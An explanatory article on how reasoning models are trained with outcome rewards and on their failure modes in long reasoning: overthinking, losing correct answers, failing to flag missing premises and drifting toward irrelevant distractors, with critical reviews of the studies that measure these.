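# Failure modes of long reasoning in language models, and training methods that correct them

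## How models are trained to reason at length

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026) cautions in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" here means only that the model outputs text that works through a task step by step, whether or not this resembles human thought.

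Long reasoning traces have brought large gains in mathematics and programming. They can also drift from the question, repeat earlier steps, justify a conclusion chosen in advance, or end with more confidence than the evidence supports. These failures are partly due to how models generate text and what their training rewards.

### Tokens, sampling and traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling.

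A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the random pick favors the most likely token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those values at T = 1, but the values become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a study of mathematical training without answer keys, used greedy decoding in its evaluations for reproducibility. Training needs varied answers, because sixteen identical answers to a question would leave nothing to compare.

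When asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, a model that answers immediately has to produce "47" almost directly from the question. A reasoning model first writes that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, then writes 33 + 20 − 6. It can use all these figures to compute the answer because it computes each new token from the text so far. The network itself does not get deeper. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, cites evidence that reasoning models use about as many layers as the base models they come from. That evidence suggests that the improvement comes from the longer text. If the model writes a wrong figure, that figure also becomes part of the text it uses to compute later tokens.

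### One step of training with an outcome reward

In the earlier stages of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the network to make the better-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very simple case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from an existing base model using only reinforcement learning. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats the following step.

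The current model samples a group of answers to each question. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and sampled 16 answers to each at temperature 1. Its template put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

A program then scores each answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. A score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an outcome reward: 1 for right, 0 for wrong. (DeepSeek added a reward for using the markers properly, which makes no difference to what follows.)

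Next comes the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an answer did than the rest of its group. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 the result depends only on the fraction p of right answers in the group, a form that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also uses. Each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If 4 of the 16 answers are right, that makes +1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

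Finally the network changes so as to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated network, divided by its probability under the network that generated it. The quantity grows when an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable or one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The clip function removes the incentive to move ρᵢ beyond a set range in one update. The last term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

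DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, or some 5.3 million sampled answers. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length jumped together. The steady rise in both could be coincidence, but the simultaneous jump is fair evidence that the extra room contributed to the gain in accuracy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* had already reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

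Researchers disagree about how much this training creates new ability and how much it brings out what the base model could already do. The step above can strengthen only answers that the model already writes occasionally. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which the base model, given enough attempts per question, caught up with its reinforcement-trained version, and others in which the trained model found solutions that the base model never produced. To reconcile these results, their survey suggests that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only if earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

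### What the reward leaves out

Three of the sixteen traces for the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5 might go as follows. The first counts 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, and answers 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The second finds 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but the two errors cancel and it also answers 47. The third counts 33 and 20 correctly but doesn't subtract the 6 numbers it counted twice, and answers 53. The first two traces receive the same reward and the same advantage. The third receives the same reward and advantage as gibberish would, though its reasoning is arguably better than the second's.

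Every token in a text also gets the same advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a token index in its notation for the advantage, but the value doesn't vary with that index. Training therefore makes both miscounts in the second trace more probable, along with everything else in it. A correct answer reached by luck gets the largest advantage when correct answers are rare. A single correct answer among sixteen gets more than twice the advantage of one among four.

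Rewarding only the final answer still tends to favor sound reasoning, because errors seldom cancel. Over millions of samples, sound methods reach the right answer more often than unsound ones and so earn more reward on average. The AIME results would be hard to explain otherwise. This advantage is smaller where guessing is easy, since a blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. The argument doesn't apply where no program can check the answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

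The formula doesn't include length either. If one trace reaches 47 in 50 tokens and another reaches it in 5,000, having redone the sum dozens of times, both get a reward of 1 and the same advantage. Unnecessary text isn't penalized unless the response reaches the maximum length. The update may even favor longer responses. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this bias, which has prompted corrected versions of GRPO. DeepSeek later added two rewards that applied to R1's traces, one for keeping to a single language and one for harmlessness, but neither assessed the quality of the reasoning. Developers who want good reasoning have to reward something besides the answer, such as the individual steps or length.

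### Distillation

In distillation, a large reasoning model writes traces, and a small model is trained to predict each next token in them. This training requires no reward and no sampling from the small model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that several small models trained this way did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

Developers also use imitation to train large models. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand example traces in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning, followed by further rounds of both. Hu and colleagues call imitation followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. According to their survey, imitation widens the range of reasoning patterns but lowers performance on questions unlike the training data, and reinforcement learning then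 recovers part of the loss.

A distilled model learns its teacher's habits as well as its method of solving problems. If the larger teacher model habitually checks a sum four times, the distilled model will tend to do so too, and nothing in its training depended on whether the checking helped.

### Epistemic discipline

An outcome reward encourages good reasoning only to the extent that it leads to right answers on checkable questions. The reward leaves four habits, together called epistemic discipline, largely to chance. Experiments can test for each of them.

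A disciplined reasoning trace stays on the question and bases its conclusion on reasons. A trace drifts when it moves away from the question or from considerations that bear on it. Experimenters can test for drift by adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem and counting how many answers change. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion comes first, and the trace emphasizes the reasons for it and downplays the reasons against it. One test for this is to hint at a preferred answer in the prompt, without changing the evidence, and see whether the conclusion changes.

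The third habit is to stop when more thought adds nothing. Models fail at this by overthinking, which is reasoning past the point where it improves the answer, or by looping, which is repeating the same text or line of argument without progress. To find where a trace should have ended, researchers can cut it off at intervals and ask for an answer at each cut. Overthinking is harmful when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and otherwise it is only wasteful. The last habit is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right, and for an overconfident model the share is lower. A reward of 0 or 1 depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the reward is the same whether the model states 51% or 99% confidence.

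In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, built for general reasoning and not specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns a problem he posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs never exceeds n raised to a power that shrinks toward 1 as n grows. The model's proof constructs arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

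Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model's work ran to hundreds of pages of logic and calculation. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), nine mathematicians who verified and simplified the proof, write that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people helped afterwards with the exposition. They quote a passage from the trace about the possibility that the best arrangements require algebraic numbers of enormous complexity, which might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The passage continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This step led to the proof, but a crude test for drift that measured only change of topic would have flagged it, because number fields belong to algebraic number theory, which is far removed from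 points in a plane.

One success is weak evidence of how often long reasoning succeeds, but others followed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. The tokens used to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 in total.

### Effort settings

Users of current models have only loose control over the reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning that a model is asked or allowed to produce. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, lists five effort levels for its Claude models, from "low" to "max". At every level, the model may skip the trace entirely, depending on its own assessment of the request, and the only hard limit is a cap on total output. OpenAI's guide lists a similar range, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every setting (GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept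 "none"). OpenAI's models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem, which users pay for but cannot see.

Anthropic's *Effort* advises starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high, the third of five effort levels, which already provides most of the gain in capability. The highest level, max, costs more than the level below it, often for only a small improvement. DeepSeek had met the same problem with simple questions in 2025. R1 spent fewer tokens on them than on hard ones, but its developers reported that it still sometimes overthought the simple ones.

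## When further reasoning loses a correct answer

A model can have the right answer halfway through a reasoning trace and still finish with a wrong one. The final answer alone doesn't reveal this harmful overthinking, since a trace that never reached the right answer also ends with a wrong one. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by cutting the trace off at successive points, asking the model for an answer at each, and recording when the answer first becomes right and whether it later becomes wrong.

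### Probing a trace for its answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each trace at its line breaks into N steps. For every i from 0 to N, they kept the first i steps, appended the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer box, and had the model fill in the box. Let τ be the smallest i that gives the right answer. A trace counts as harmful overthinking if τ exists but the full trace ends in a wrong answer. The harmful rate, H, is the share of all questions for which this happens.

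An ideal rule would stop every trace at τ. Its accuracy would equal the model's ordinary accuracy plus H, because it would correct exactly the harmful cases. The rule is unusable in practice, since finding τ requires the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy could be gained by stopping at the right point. The potential gain was large for two open-weight models on both GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the 2025 AIME.

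| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Stop at τ | Average steps, full trace | Average steps, stop at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The study mostly tested five models that reason about both images and text. Their harmful rates ranged from about 4% on a benchmark of diagrams to more than 20% on a hard visual mathematics benchmark. In 4,842 harmful cases, a judge model compared the full trace with the last truncated trace that gave the right answer. Arithmetic errors were not the most common fault for any model on any benchmark. More often, the model misread the picture or drew a conclusion that its own reasoning didn't support. In one case, a model correctly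 answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though it had explained that herring would increase.

The rates of harmful overthinking are probably too high, because one lucky guess at any cut is enough for a trace to count as having been right. A trace of 372 steps gives 373 chances. If a model that didn't know the answer had an independent 1% chance of guessing it at each cut, it would guess it at least once 98% of the time. Successive cuts share most of their text, so the guesses are far from independent, but a model that wavers among four options will often give the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what guessing would produce. That is a fair point, but the two groups contain different questions,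 and the free-form ones may have been harder.

### Whether stopping earlier prevents the harm

Ending a reasoning trace sooner might keep the model from losing a correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops the trace once the answer has stayed the same for K consecutive steps.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| K = 5 | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
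| K = 2 | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that shorter reasoning removes waste but not harm. The rise in H is weak evidence for this. A rule that stops traces early can raise H, because some traces go from right to wrong and back, and the rule may stop them while they are wrong. But accuracy plus H is the share of traces that were right at some cut, and stopping the same traces early can't increase that share. Here it rises from 76.6% to 82.7% at K = 5, so either the rows come from different traces or at least one figure is wrong. The small loss of accuracy is easier to believe, since a rule that stops at a stable answer also stops at a stable wrong one.

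The study also compared two separately trained models. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose whether to reason at all, averaged 11.2 reasoning steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, and was almost equally accurate. DualMind-VLM also had a lower harmful rate (8.6% compared with 11.1%), so shorter reasoning may help somewhat.

Stopping early also cuts off traces that would have recovered. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimates how often this happens by cutting a trace at some point, letting the model continue freely from there many times, and counting how often it ends up right. Forcing an answer at the cut shows only what the model would say then, not whether it could still reach the right answer with more reasoning.

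### Sixteen answers at every cut

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at each cut instead of one. Six open-weight models answered 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, and the team cut them about every 256 tokens. For a trace of n steps, P(k) is the share of the 16 answers that are right after k steps, L(k) is the number of tokens up to that point, and k* is the earliest cut at which P is highest. The two measures are

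$$\mathrm{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \mathrm{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

The overthinking ratio (OR) is the share of a trace's tokens that come after accuracy peaks. Accuracy degradation (AD) is the drop in accuracy from that peak to the end of the trace. If accuracy peaks when the trace is cut after 2,000 tokens, with 14 of 16 answers right, and the full 8,000-token trace gets 12 of 16 right, then OR is 75% and AD is 12.5 percentage points.

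On average, 64.3% of tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 9.03 points from there to the end. The average drop for individual models ranged from 5.64 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to 13.40 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems that these models nearly always solve, 78.8% of tokens came after the peak but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, 61.4% of tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

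Part of this loss is still an artifact, because k* is the highest of many noisy measurements. If the model's true chance of answering correctly were 50% at every cut of a trace, the best of 30 cuts with 16 answers each would score about 75% by luck, and AD would be about 25 points even though the model had lost nothing. Guan and colleagues recomputed AD with fewer answers per cut and got 11.07 points with 4, 9.87 with 8 and 9.34 with 12. These figures and the 9.03 points for 16 answers lie almost exactly on the curve 7.0 + 8.2/√m, where m is the number of answers per cut. If the curve holds for larger m, the loss would level off at about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that most of the measured loss is real.

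Early in a trace, steps that raised accuracy outnumbered steps that lowered it. Later, decreases made up a larger share of the steps that changed accuracy, but most steps left it unchanged. The loss from further reasoning is also small compared with the overall gain from reasoning. The models averaged 36% accuracy when forced to answer without reasoning and 72% at the end of the full trace.

Choosing between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question with perfect hindsight would raise that 72% to only about 73%. Choosing the best token limit for each question would give 76%, and choosing the best stopping point for each trace would give 81%, though the same luck that inflates AD also inflates this last figure. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing when to stop each trace. The three published stopping methods that the team adapted all fell short of these upper limits.

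*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured only wasted reasoning, since all 1,880 traces it used ended in correct answers. Depending on the model and benchmark, 61% to 93% of steps came after the first point at which the model gave the right answer when its trace was cut off. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same truncated traces instead of the original model, the range was 31% to 60%. The paper also proves that no finite stopping point is optimal under an outcome reward, which ignores length. This can hold only where further reasoning doesn't lower accuracy, because where it does, the outcome reward itself favors stopping.

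All these methods require experimenters to cut and continue a model's reasoning trace. Users of OpenAI's closed models cannot see the trace, so the figures come from open-weight models, many of them small.

### Why long traces look worse than they are

Long traces are usually wrong more often than short ones, but this does little to show that the extra reasoning causes the errors, because models both write more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

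Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time with short traces and 92% with long ones, and hard questions 20% of the time with short traces and 30% with long ones. Longer reasoning helps on both kinds of question. Now suppose that 90 of 100 traces on easy questions are short, and 90 of 100 traces on hard questions are long. The expected numbers of correct answers are as follows.

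| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9.2 of 10 (92%) |
| Hard questions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| All questions | 83 of 100 (83%) | 36.2 of 100 (36%) |

Accuracy falls from 83% to 36% in the pooled row because most short traces come from easy questions and most long ones from hard questions. A fair test has to compare short and long traces on the same question.

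### Varying length on the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models and correlated length with correctness, after subtracting each question's average to remove differences between questions. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct, most consistently on the harder mathematics questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the effect of length depended on how hard the question was for the model. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces, and fell when traces were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or far too hard for the model.

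Sampling the same question repeatedly removes differences between questions, but a trace may still be long because it has already gone wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore took traces that had ended in wrong answers, deleted a failed branch from each, and let the model continue from what remained. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first failed branch raised the chance of a right answer from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last one raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. The test favors the edit because it used only failed traces, where going back to any earlier point undoes some of what went wrong. Even so, the result suggests that failed attempts left in the text do more damage than length itself.

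Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, compared Qwen3-235B-A22B with reasoning on and off on date arithmetic at five levels of difficulty. Reasoning raised accuracy from 95.9% to 99.4% at the easiest level and from 8.7% to 45.4% at the hardest. The 37-point gain at the hardest level hardly supports their claim that reasoning is useless on tasks beyond a model's capacity. They also found a common pattern in the reasoning traces, which they call the Explorer, in which a model may find the right answer early and keep trying alternatives.

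In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled reasoning length directly. They appended "Wait" if the model began to finish before its reasoning budget ran out, and made it answer once the budget was used up. They tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on the same 60 AIME problems. This is the right design, and it shows that returns diminish. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000.

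The evidence that further reasoning then lowers accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points to 54.9% at 16,000 tokens, but with 60 problems and one answer per problem, the smallest possible drop is 1.7 points. The counts of answers that flipped from right to wrong have a worse problem. Zhou and colleagues define each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should fall as the starting budget rises. Instead, they rise from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where the count should be zero. The 83 can't be the number of flips at a single step either, because there are only 60 problems.

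The study also looked at traces that grew long without forcing, to show that the appended "Wait" had not caused the decline, and again found lower accuracy at greater lengths. But this check pools different questions, so it has the same flaw as the pooled row in the table above. The study's better evidence comes from GPQA, where accuracy fell slightly after a long rise, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions out of 198.

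### Questions with a missing premise

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. For example, a model asked for the value of ln(a + b) without being given a or b should say that the values are missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) created 582 such questions by removing one necessary number from grade-school word problems, and compared them with the originals. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the missing information and either declined to answer or asked for that information.

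| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing premise | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces included doubt that the question could be solved, on average at about the second step, but the model abstained in only 16.5% of its answers. This closely resembles harmful overthinking, because the right response appears early in the trace and the model then abandons it. The result for o1 shows that training in reasoning doesn't have to cause this failure.

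Fan and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning that sets too few limits on length. The outcome reward may also contribute more directly, because if every training question has an answer, a model is never rewarded for declining to give one but is sometimes rewarded for guessing. Distillation can spread the habit with few examples. A small Qwen model wrote longer answers and abstained less often after fine-tuning on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas.

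More recent work tries to train models out of this habit. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) has the model judge whether a question is answerable before it starts solving, and stop if it isn't. Judging first can miss gaps that appear only after some work. When Fan and colleagues removed premises from competition problems, even o1 abstained just 30.8% of the time. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to favor responses more helpful than refusal, such as asking for the missing fact or giving an answer conditional on it. Its benchmark has 274 human-checked questions.

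### When models stop too early

A model that always stopped early would avoid all these failures but do badly on hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for both reasoning too long and stopping too early. One part has 1,460 simple questions, such as how many centimeters there are in a meter. The other has 610 hard puzzles and competition mathematics problems. The hard part includes only tasks on which a small Qwen3 model with reasoning beat a model more than a hundred times larger without reasoning by over 10 percentage points. Because these tasks were chosen for benefiting from reasoning, they can't show how common such tasks are.

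On simple questions, a correct answer gets less credit the more reasoning tokens the model uses, and none at 1,000 tokens. On hard questions, only accuracy counts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the two halves, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 33 models, with 78.6% on the simple half, 65.0% on the hard half and 71.1% overall.

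Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on simple questions only from 96.9% to 98.3%, and used about 1,600 tokens per question. On hard questions, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%. The gain on hard questions is several times larger than the losses Guan and colleagues measured after accuracy peaked, although the tasks differ.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried existing methods for shortening reasoning, some of which train models for brevity. Accuracy on the hard half fell in five of six combinations of model and method, by up to 13 points. The exception was AdaptThink, which trains a model to decide when to reason. It cut tokens on simple questions by 82% and raised accuracy on hard ones by 1.8 points. Telling several Qwen3 models in the prompt not to overthink cut tokens on simple questions by 23% without lowering accuracy there, but lowered accuracy on the hard half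 by about one point.

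## Drift toward irrelevant details and misleading patterns

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to work on details irrelevant to the question. The model can then reach a wrong answer even when every calculation is correct. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models at different reasoning lengths on tasks they built to provoke this drift. They call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

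### Controlled and natural length

In the controlled condition, the team set a reasoning budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, with an instruction in capitals to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, the team used the built-in low, medium and high effort settings instead. It ran every question three times at each budget and compared average accuracy across budgets. In the natural condition, the prompt contained no budget. The team sampled five traces per question, ranked them by length, and averaged accuracy at each rank across questions.

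Both conditions compare traces of different lengths on the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. But only the controlled condition can show that length causes errors. In the natural condition, a trace may be long because the model had already gone wrong, whereas in the controlled condition the team chose each budget before the model wrote anything. The controlled condition is less realistic, since telling a model to use 4,096 tokens on a trivial question may suggest that the question is hard. The team also tried telling models that they didn't have to use the whole budget, to address this problem.

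### Counting two pieces of fruit

The simplest task opens with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors separate the statement from the question. They are either mathematical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code, with 2,500 questions of each kind.

With little or no reasoning, the models nearly always got the mathematical version right. In the controlled condition, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on this version fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew longer. With code as the distractor, it fell to about 80%. In the traces, models often reached the wrong answer by starting with the distractors, considering the simple answer, then returning to the distractors. Gema and colleagues also saw models trying to use every piece of information in the prompt,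 which would work well on most exam problems. Opus 4's accuracy still fell when it was told it didn't have to use its whole token budget, though by less on the code version, so the instruction to use it all doesn't fully explain the effect.

DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest traces to 30% in its longest. But this happened only in the natural condition, and R1 showed no clear trend when the team set the budget. Confusion that made the traces longer would produce the same pattern, so the drop is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

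OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the mathematical version. On the code version, its accuracy rose with effort in the controlled condition but remained below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's decline. Gema and colleagues caution that o3's short traces on the mathematical version may partly explain its stability there. Effort settings may also be a poor way to lengthen traces. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the setting made almost no difference to how much two models wrote on arithmetic problems.

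### Which distractors do harm

Irrelevant text isn't always harmful. When Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematics and code with philosophical musings, facts about cognitive biases or remarks about how language models behave, accuracy fell by at most two points. They found no decline on three standard sets of arithmetic word problems or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant details to such problems. But reasoning traces on these arithmetic sets stayed under 1,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long reasoning. Accuracy also stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning on most of the nine tasks where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones.

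Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They tested five small and medium-sized open models, keeping each problem fixed and varying the material around it. Added problems did the most damage when they suggested a competing rule or operation, and little when the question made clear which part of the prompt mattered. Probabilities and code could therefore compete with a counting question, since they also look like something to calculate.

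The closest follow-up to the counting task is *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which used models from 2025. The researchers added distracting text to eleven existing benchmarks: random documents, unrelated chats, or "hard negatives", which are written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 80.2 to 57.0. The headline result, a drop of up to 80% for a small distilled model, depends on the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. That model's ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

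Lee and colleagues also ranked five traces per question by length. Without distractors, the trends were mixed, but with hard negatives, longer traces were less accurate on every benchmark and model they tested. Ranking by length has the same weakness as the natural condition.

Irrelevant text has little effect on some newer open models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Most models remained stable with 32 added rules, and Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 added rules. Distractors may be harder to ignore when they are instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid instructions in reference text and found that, with reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. Turning reasoning on helped only when the model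 was large enough.

### Familiar framings

A question can also mislead a model by resembling a famous one. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of well-known paradoxes. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning, and their traces typically began with a comparison to the birthday paradox, followed by the mathematics needed to solve the real paradox.

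Adding mathematical distractors to these questions made the models more accurate in the controlled condition, with o3 improving the most. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that the distractors hid the resemblance. The same error appears in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025). One puzzle states that some rabbits are permanently infertile, but the model changes this to temporarily infertile, which turns the puzzle back into the standard Fibonacci problem.

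Familiar patterns can mislead models even without long reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the ordinary reading is correct. The models averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Models were also less accurate on an altered riddle if they could recite the original.

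More reasoning may even help here. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability problems with disguised versions of them. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and models without an active chain of thought did worst.

### Grades and logic puzzles

A spurious feature seems relevant to a prediction but has little real connection with it. To test whether reasoning draws models toward such features, Gema and colleagues gave them details of 500 students' lives, such as study hours, sleep hours and stress levels, and asked them to predict each student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time, which was a sensible assumption to make before seeing any data. As its reasoning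 budget grew, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely, which was plausible but made them less accurate.

Showing the models 8 or 16 other students with their grades made every model more accurate and removed the decline for all but o3-mini. In their traces, models looked for the most similar students among the examples. They seem to have relied on these better guides instead of their assumptions, which the examples may not have corrected.

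The last task used 200 "zebra puzzles", in which a solver works out each person's position and properties from a list of clues. In the natural condition, all nine models were less accurate in their longer traces. In the shortest traces, models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made. In the controlled condition, four models improved with a larger budget and the others showed no clear trend. (The main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1, but the study's summary table lists the trend as noisy.) Losing track of the clues thus seems to lengthen traces, but there is little sign that a larger budget causes models to lose track.

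Across all nine models, the trend counts depend heavily on the condition. A trend counts as clear if the change exceeds a set minimum and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Controlled: no clear trend | Natural: worse | Natural: better | Natural: no clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematics | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
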